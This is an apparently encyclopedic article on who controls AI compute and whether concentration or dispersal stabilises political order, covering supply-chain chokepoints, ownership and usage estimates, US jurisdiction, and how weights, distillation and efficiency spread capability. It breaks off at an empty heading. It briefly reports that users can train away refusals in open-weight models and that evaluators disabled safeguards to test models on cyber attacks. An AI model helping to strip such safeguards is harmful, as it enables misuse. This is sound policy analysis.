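# Control of AI Compute and the Stability of Political Order

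## AI compute, control and political order

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Building one of the most capable systems requires tens of thousands of these chips working together. A few firms, subject to the laws of a few governments, make or own most of them. Anyone who can decide how the chips are used has some influence over who gets advanced AI. The political question is whether order is safer when a few actors hold that power or when many do. This question arises within a state, among companies, agencies and the government, and also between states.

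### Training, inference and how people count them

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. During training, chips run large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Inference is running the trained model to do work, such as answering a question or writing code. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run inference, and weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy.

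A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude that most AI compute goes to inference. They cite Amazon's estimate that inference made up 90% of its workload and Google's figure of 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Those numbers are old, but whatever the exact split, compute limits both who can build a model and how much work the model can do once it exists. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, while a service used by the mass public needs thousands.

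Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while the speed of a chip or cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster rated at exactly that speed would reach the model threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, if every chip ran at its rated speed throughout, though in practice no cluster achieves this. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated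 speed.

Governments count FLOP because training compute is related to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's basic measure of error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. Developers have acted on these laws by using more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so much of the growth came from spending more on bigger clusters, which limits the field to developers who can afford them. FLOP are still only a rough proxy for capability. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts how proteins fold, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations.

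### One chip's route to a developer

The most advanced AI chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns at nanometre scale on thin slices of silicon, or wafers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for members of Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), explains that the process takes place in a near-perfect vacuum, because even air absorbs the light, and that the factory repeats it dozens of times with extreme precision.

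ASML sells such machines to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). One of TSMC's customers is Nvidia, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, and has no factory of its own. TSMC prints Nvidia's design on wafers, which are then cut into separate chips. The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A GPU is of little use alone, so vendors build it into a server with ordinary processors, storage and an operating system. Hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data centres, install these servers by the thousand, with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. Developers then train models on them. Google and Meta own chips for their own use, but most developers rent.

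How few firms stand at each step is a matter of record. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) that competition authorities use. It is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A monopoly has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, and a market of four equal-sized firms has an index of 2,500. The index is easiest to read by dividing 10,000 by it, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

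| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) | one firm, about 86% | no index | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

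The shares are market figures for 2025. The cloud row needs the most caution because it measures revenue from all cloud services, which Akimitsu labels a stand-in for installed computing capacity. Even so, the gap between cloud and the steps before it is too wide to be explained by how the shares were measured.

A chokepoint is a step with so few providers that one of them, or its government, can cut others off. Losing supply is often a bigger worry than high prices. Akimitsu argues that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price adds about 0.01%, but without the material the chip can't be made at all. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that some AI hardware needs. China produces about 99% of the primary supply, and in 2024 it banned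 exports to the United States.

Control of compute is the power to decide what chips are used for, and it varies considerably along the supply chain. ASML cannot decide what a developer trains, but it can refuse to sell a chipmaking machine, and the Dutch government can forbid the sale. Either decision reduces the supply of chips years later. A cloud owner can cut off a customer the same day, but only from its own data centres. Governments may have legal authority over either firm without owning any chips.

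### Four properties that make compute governable

Compute governance is the use of rules about chips and data centres to influence who can build or run AI. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why it is feasible, comparing compute with data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models, which a government might also try to control.

Compute is detectable because AI supercomputers can contain tens of thousands of chips and draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. One cluster of 20,000 H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can usually find such buildings, though an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Inspectors can't determine from satellite images what work is being done inside, so they also need the owner's records or some technical sign. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,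 reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while one user occupies the chip, another cannot. Published algorithms can be used by many people at once and are hard to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

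The third property of compute is that it is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure each chip's speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas no one has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Regulators can therefore set numerical thresholds, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, which applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari cautions that such rules still depend on developers' own figures, because no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

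The last property is the concentrated supply chain. Unlike the others, which belong to the hardware, it describes the market at a particular time. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it could change, and Ansari doesn't list it as a basic property, treating it instead as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking.

The four properties are as useful to other users as to public-spirited ones. If a regulator can find an unlicensed cluster, a ruling party can find the one its opponents rent. Anyone physically able to cut off a reckless developer can also cut off a competitor or a newspaper. A supply chain with few firms is easier to inspect, but it also leaves customers without other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" that can serve public safety and can also entrench authoritarian regimes. Which it does depends on who makes the decisions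 and who can overrule them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the possible arrangements, any of which could apply to the same chip, by whether the right to decide rests with private owners, a central regulator, or a community of users who make and change the rules together.

### Concentration, dispersal and what to count

Concentration and dispersal describe how many independent decision-makers hold control. The terms mean little unless one specifies the kind of control. Sastry and colleagues write that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed" and also that the chip supply chain is extremely concentrated. Both can be true, since the first concerns the use of computers and the second their production. Whether one counts firms or countries matters as much. Akimitsu finds that the production of frontier models, the most capable of their time,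 is fragmented among firms (a concentration index near 500) but highly concentrated among countries (above 5,000, on provisional figures for 2026).

Even a single arrangement can be hard to classify as concentrating or dispersing power. One speculative proposal that Sastry and colleagues discuss would let a very large training run start only if several parties approved it cryptographically, somewhat as nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. This disperses power because no one could start a dangerous run alone, but it also lets each signatory block everyone else, which is a large power for one party to hold. Whether that veto counts as concentrated power depends on whether the greater fear is that one party will start a run or that it will stop one.

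### Order, stability and justice

Political order is the settled arrangement by which people are governed and states deal with each other. Within a state, it includes a government that can make decisions, courts and police that enforce them, and an accepted way of transferring power. States have no common government, so order between them rests on borders, treaties, alliances, and each state's expectation of what the others will do if attacked.

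Stability is a political order's ability to survive shocks without a coup, civil conflict, war or loss of governing capacity. A shock might be a disputed election, a financial crash, or the discovery that a rival has gained a sudden military lead. A government that can no longer collect taxes or keep its hospitals running has lost governing capacity, even if there is no violence.

A stable political order can be unjust. A dictator whose informers discovered every conspiracy and whose army had no reason to defect could survive every shock, and for the people under him that stability would be part of the harm, because it would remove the hope of anything better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, lists a "stable, global authoritarian regime" as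 a catastrophe alongside war between great powers and misuse by malicious actors. Showing that some distribution of compute would make order more stable is therefore not enough to justify that distribution.

A stable political order can still change. A parliamentary state may replace its government every few years and rewrite its tax law each time, and it is stable as long as the losers leave office and the police keep answering calls. An order that has barely changed for a long time can still be weak. One party ruled the Soviet Union for about seven decades, but the state dissolved within months of a failed coup in August 1991.

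### Two competing claims

The case against concentrating control of AI compute is that it invites domination. People are dominated when someone can interfere in their lives at will and they cannot effectively stop it, even if the interference never comes. On this view, if a few decision-makers control the compute on which an economy, an army and a civil service run, they can impose terms on everyone else, and elections, courts and rivals will lose the power to check them. The same concern applies between states when one country can cut off another's access to compute.

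Opponents of dispersing control of AI compute argue that it invites conflict and misuse. They say that some of the many independent holders will be malicious or careless, and that no authority will be able to stop them all. Rival states, or rival factions within a state, may each arm themselves for fear of what the others are doing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers both concentration and dispersal and calls neither "automatically safe". By its standard, concentration alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow. A complete argument must also explain how influence leads to harm and why the available means of correction fail. The same standard applies to arguments about dispersal.

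A person can hold both claims, and Barnett and Scher come close to doing so when they rate possible futures by risk. For a single US government project that races for control of AI, they rate the risk of misuse low and the risk of a bad lock-in high. For a lightly regulated private industry, they rate misuse high and lock-in in the middle. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the two researchers have a declared preference for another course. They also rate the risk of war higher under the national project than under private industry, which complicates the simple case against dispersal. Concentrating control of compute within one country may alarm governments abroad. Control can also be dispersed among states but concentrated within each, as it would be if ten governments each took command of all the compute on their own territory.

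## Who controls AI compute, counted by use, ownership, location and law

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how many AI chips exist and who has them, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that about 700,000 Amazon-designed AI chips were running at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was probably the only customer or close to it. Anthropic decides what the chips compute, within the terms of its contract, and Amazon owns them. The chips are in the United States, so US officials can inspect the buildings. Because both companies are American, the US government also has legal authority over the owner and the customer.

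Control of compute can mean using chips, owning them, hosting them on one's territory, or having legal authority over their owner or maker. The US government hosts Amazon's chips in Indiana and also has legal authority over Amazon. If Amazon had put the same chips in Ireland, the Irish government would host them, but the US government would still have authority over Amazon.

### Five companies own most AI compute

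Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about 25% of the total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta has about 10%.

Companies seldom disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI works mainly from estimates of how many chips of each type Nvidia, AMD and the other vendors have sold. It derives these largely from the vendors' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it repeats the calculation with different plausible values and reports the median. In most cases it counts a chip once the seller has delivered it, which may be months before anyone switches it on. It credits a rented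 chip to the cloud company that rents it out. Where outside investors own part of a data centre, it may still credit the chips to the technology company. The 71% therefore measures which companies control the hardware and is a poor guide to who legally owns it.

The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, SpaceX, research laboratories, ordinary businesses and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI. Governments seem to own little of it directly. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls sovereign AI, projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Most of the owners of these projects also appear to be companies.

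These shares give a rough value for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares introduced in the previous section. Suppose Google has 25%, Meta has 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the remaining 36 points evenly, while every other owner is tiny. The index is then about 1,160, equivalent to 8.6 owners of equal size. A less even split, or a sizeable owner among the rest, would make ownership more concentrated.

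### The largest users are mostly tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of large owners because their cloud partners own virtually all the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. The hyperscalers could pay for data centres with profits from their older businesses. Renting by the year lets a young company use compute without first raising the money for buildings and chips, but the rent is high. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute and Anthropic $6.8 billion.

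Both companies are near the top when compute is counted by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all the compute that five of the leading frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from its medians.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
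|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| All five | 6,127,000 | – | 100% | 0.222 |

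The evidence behind the medians varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's figure rests mostly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts.

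Epoch AI has a fair idea of how much compute Google and Meta own in total, but has to guess how much of it goes to each company's frontier laboratory. For Google, it starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents the company owns, assumes that 69% were operating, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind, which comes to 1.58 million. Epoch says the 46% involves "significant guesswork" and that anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

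There is also some doubt about what should count as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research. Epoch leaves them out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise it by up to a quarter.

### From 4.5 users to one government

The squared shares in the table add up to 0.222, an index of about 2,220. Since 1 / 0.222 = 4.5, compute is spread among the five developers about as evenly as it would be among 4.5 developers of equal size. The result doesn't depend much on which values we choose within Epoch's intervals. The most unequal values give the equivalent of 3.6 equal-sized developers, and the most equal values give 4.9.

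Counting the same 6.1 million H100-equivalents by the government with legal authority over the developers gives the United States the whole share, because all five developers are American companies or parts of one. The index is then 10,000, and the effective number of holders is one instead of 4.5, though the chips' location and ownership are unchanged. The 4.5 is somewhat reassuring if the worry is one company dominating the frontier, but not if the worry is what a single government might do. How far Washington could direct the five is a separate legal question.

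The 4.5 describes only the relations among five developers that Epoch selected for their size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Much of the rest goes to systems that choose advertisements and posts for Meta's and Google's users. Some also goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in biology, robotics and video.

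Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, and one reason is that the number of working chips is uncertain. Sellers had delivered chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not fully installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were working, and the five developers' 6.1 million is 38% of that. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were working and the share rises to 51%, although the Google and Meta estimates would also fall because they depend on the same delay. The developers' share is therefore probably, but not certainly, less than half.

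On the 16 million figure, the five developers contribute about 325 points to a worldwide index of use. If all the other users were tiny, that would be equivalent to 31 equal-sized users. The true number must be lower, because some of the others, such as Meta's advertising systems, are large. Use still looks much more dispersed than ownership, for which the figures allowed the equivalent of at most 8.6 equal-sized owners.

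This may not last. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch doubts that chip production could keep up with such growth in compute for long without a transformation of the economy. The December 2025 figures will also be out of date soon, since Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

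Use can also change hands much faster than ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. The deal would not change a count of compute by owner, but in a count by user, all of Colossus 1 would move from SpaceX, the smallest of the five developers, to Anthropic, the third largest. Anthropic would then depend on a competitor for those chips.

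### Where the chips are

The newest estimates by country use customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (updated October 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Taiwan's export records cover most of the world's supply.

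According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because export controls and reliance on weaker models leave it with slower chips. India has 1.6% of world compute, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

Epoch AI estimated earlier that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large clusters and China had 15%. That estimate counted known clusters, while the newer one follows shipments, so the drop from 15% to 10% is not good evidence that China is losing ground. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the cluster data, warn that its Chinese figures are lower bounds because researchers can verify only some of China's systems.

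Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count by location assigns to the country where the chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese users could reach, at home or remotely, and separately estimates the total from what China's models would need for training and use. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the article says this figure is unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

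### The Oxford census and how the press reported it

In another widely circulated set of figures, reported by GZERO Media, nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs, and American companies run 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The figures originally come from a study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), which examines how much AI compute is on each country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the chips.

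In the original study, the 70% is the approximate combined share of the global market held by the nine public cloud providers sampled, three each from the United States, China and Europe. The researchers counted those providers' sites. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres) had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any of the 132, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

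| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hubs on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| AI hubs that its companies run | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

The United States hosts a fifth of the hubs, but American companies operate two-thirds of them. The zero under "Elsewhere" results from the choice of providers, and the census leaves out smaller local clouds and companies such as Meta that build for themselves. It also counts a small site in São Paulo the same as an enormous one in Virginia, which is why the American share by location is so much lower than Epoch's 72%. For the same reason, the census can't support the GZERO article's claim that the United States and China together control 90% of the world's computing power.

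### How far American law reaches

International law gives governments two grounds for claiming authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) used both principles to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim to regulate. They collected public reports on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and recorded who operated each one.

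American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, which stands in for computing capacity. Another firm's estimate puts 54% of capacity on American soil. Adding the American-run part of the other 46% gives

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

or about 76% of the world's compute. For projects with a reported AI purpose, American companies operated 56% of the value, and the total comes to 80%.

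The 54% covers large data centres in general, but it can be replaced with Epoch's newer location figures for AI chips. If American companies operate all of the 72% of AI compute in the United States, none of the 10% in China, and 56% of the remaining 18%, their share of the total is 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) = 0.82. This estimate combines delivered chips with announced investments, so it can't be more precise than "about four-fifths".

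Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value in their data. American companies were the operators for about three-quarters of the rest, so the 76% figure may be too low. It may also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres and few of them are likely to have American operators. A claim to authority is also weaker than control. The host government usually has a claim to the same building, and which government prevails depends on what each can enforce, what they have agreed, and which one the company chooses to obey.

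Still fewer governments have jurisdiction over the chipmakers. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian report on the Oxford analysis, reports that American companies supplied over 95% of the AI chips and that only the United States and China have any chips from domestic makers. TSMC, which manufactures almost all the leading chips, is subject first to the government of Taiwan, which could stop new shipments but has no practical control over chips already running in Indiana.

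## How copying, efficiency and distributed training spread capability

Capability can spread without any chip changing hands. A company can publish a model's weights, or a thief can copy them. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Researchers also keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less compute. Concentrated compute therefore keeps a given capability concentrated only for a while. How long depends partly on how the capability spreads and partly on how much of it someone needs.

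### Published weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the company also can't monitor how people use the model or ban a user, and that users can often train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The analysis also notes benefits for users, who can run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change.

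Having a model's weights is not enough to rebuild it, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Anyone who wants a better model must train one or wait for the developer to release one, which it may choose not to do. Alibaba, for instance, published the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025 but released Qwen3-Max that September only through its own service. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took about three times as much training compute, though it calls that figure speculative. Publishing weights spreads capability only as long as some of the companies that can afford large training runs choose to do it.

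### Weights without chips

Someone who holds the weights still needs chips for every task the model works on. Suppose an opposition party downloads a model with a trillion weights, each of which takes up one byte. The file is 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the party needs at least thirteen of them just to load the model, and it buys two servers with eight each. If these 16 chips can work on 200 tasks at once, a government that commands a million such chips could work on

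200 × (1,000,000 / 16) = 12.5 million

tasks at once. The 200 is an assumption, but the government's advantage of 62,500 to one doesn't depend on it. The party's model is exactly as capable as the government's. The party can use it to go through the state budget or draft a bill, but it can't read every citizen's messages, and the government perhaps could.

The party could rent more chips. Even the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used rented cloud chips to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model (CAISI, 2026). But the owner of rented chips can cut off the tenant. For this reason, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing weights does not by itself spread capability on a large scale. Governments can still intervene at the large clusters that serve many users.

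That point of control weakens as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 analysis which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the result of the training run without needing the chips that produced it. The trillion-weight file in the example would fit on a portable drive, and the owner may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. A US rule of January 2025, which Washington soon dropped, would have restricted the export of some weights, but preventing theft depends on good security.

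In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades a developer's protection by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers who put modest effort into any one target, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 stops their top-priority operations. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach level 5 without further research and help from national security agencies.

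Theft does not necessarily spread capability very far. Only level 4 or 5 security would stop the most capable attackers, who work for states. Some of those states have plenty of chips to run a stolen model and good reasons not to share it. Such a theft would add one powerful holder to the few at the frontier, whereas publication makes the model available to everyone who can afford a server.

### Learning from another model's answers

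In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer needs only access to the service, not the stronger model's weights. Because good answers are expensive to obtain in other ways, this can save a great deal of research and compute. The stronger model's owner can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers.

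Distillation has two limits. A stronger model has to exist first, so the technique is better for following than for leading. The new model also learns only from the stronger one's outputs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may be an example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of writing code that exploits flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

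The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap in cyber skills. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards against helping with attacks, but the public versions keep them, so a developer who collected answers from the public versions could end up with few good examples of hacking. The two institutes did not test this explanation, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into that area.

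### Efficiency against growth

Better algorithms spread capability even if nobody publishes, steals or imitates a model. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. After three years, the same capability takes 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they cut it to a sixth each year, it takes 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that the leading developers increase the compute in their largest training runs fivefold each year.

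| Years from now | Same capability, efficiency 3× a year | Same capability, efficiency 6× a year | Largest run, growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

Better algorithms let more developers reach a fixed capability, but the frontier stays with whoever has the most compute. After three years, even at the slower rate, a developer can reproduce the capability with a twenty-seventh of the original compute. By then the largest runs use 125 times as much compute as the original run, along with the same better algorithms, so their effective compute is 125 × 27 = 3,375 times the original.

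The same assumptions give a rough answer to how long a compute advantage lasts. Suppose a leader always has k times as much compute as a follower, and both use the same algorithms. What the leader can do with its compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, so the follower reaches any given level later by

lag in years = ln k / ln 15

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind, and one with a hundredth is about twenty months behind. These lags hold only if the follower's compute also grows fivefold each year, which a university or a small country is unlikely to manage. A group whose compute stays the same falls further behind every year, although it keeps gaining capabilities that used to be out of its reach.

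Comparing two models gives a rough idea of how quickly training becomes more efficient. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 133. A higher score with about a sixth of the compute implies that efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.8 per year, if this pair is typical.

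Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 also fit the simple model badly. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute and scored 147. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 86 times less. Efficiency gains of three to six times a year would reduce the compute needed by only two or three times over that period. Epoch's compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute poorly. Developers of open-weight models may also need less compute because they distill stronger models, or score higher because they prepare for the public tests. Whichever of these factors explain the gap, training compute alone is a poor guide to how soon others will catch up.

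Some capabilities never needed frontier compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one Nvidia H200 chip. It also describes a Chinese-origin dataset for training a system to find radar and missile parts in images of American and allied destroyers. Such systems do only one job and can't replace a general model, but controlling large clusters gives a government very little leverage over its opponents' ability to do that job.

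### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that that day's best open-weight model matched. It counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of calculations, each using a different random sample of the test results. This standard is lenient. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

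AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models of four months earlier, and on a 32-step network attack it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. But the models it matched came out before April 2026, when two new closed models brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened.

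AISI estimates that a full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The opposition party with 16 chips could easily afford that, so some dangers of wide access do not require many chips.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is harder to argue that a rival government picked tests to make DeepSeek look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rests on private tests or answers, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The company also changed several of the tasks, so the move to private tests may not explain all of the increase,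 but tuning models to public tests would produce this pattern.

The latest estimate of the lag is among the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a related Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

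Most of these estimates therefore fall between three and eight months, and the upper half of that range is more believable for tasks that developers can't prepare for. They all measure the lag from a closed model's public release, or near it, but a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The lag that matters for what a company or its government could do with a secret lead is longer, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

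### Linked clusters and volunteers

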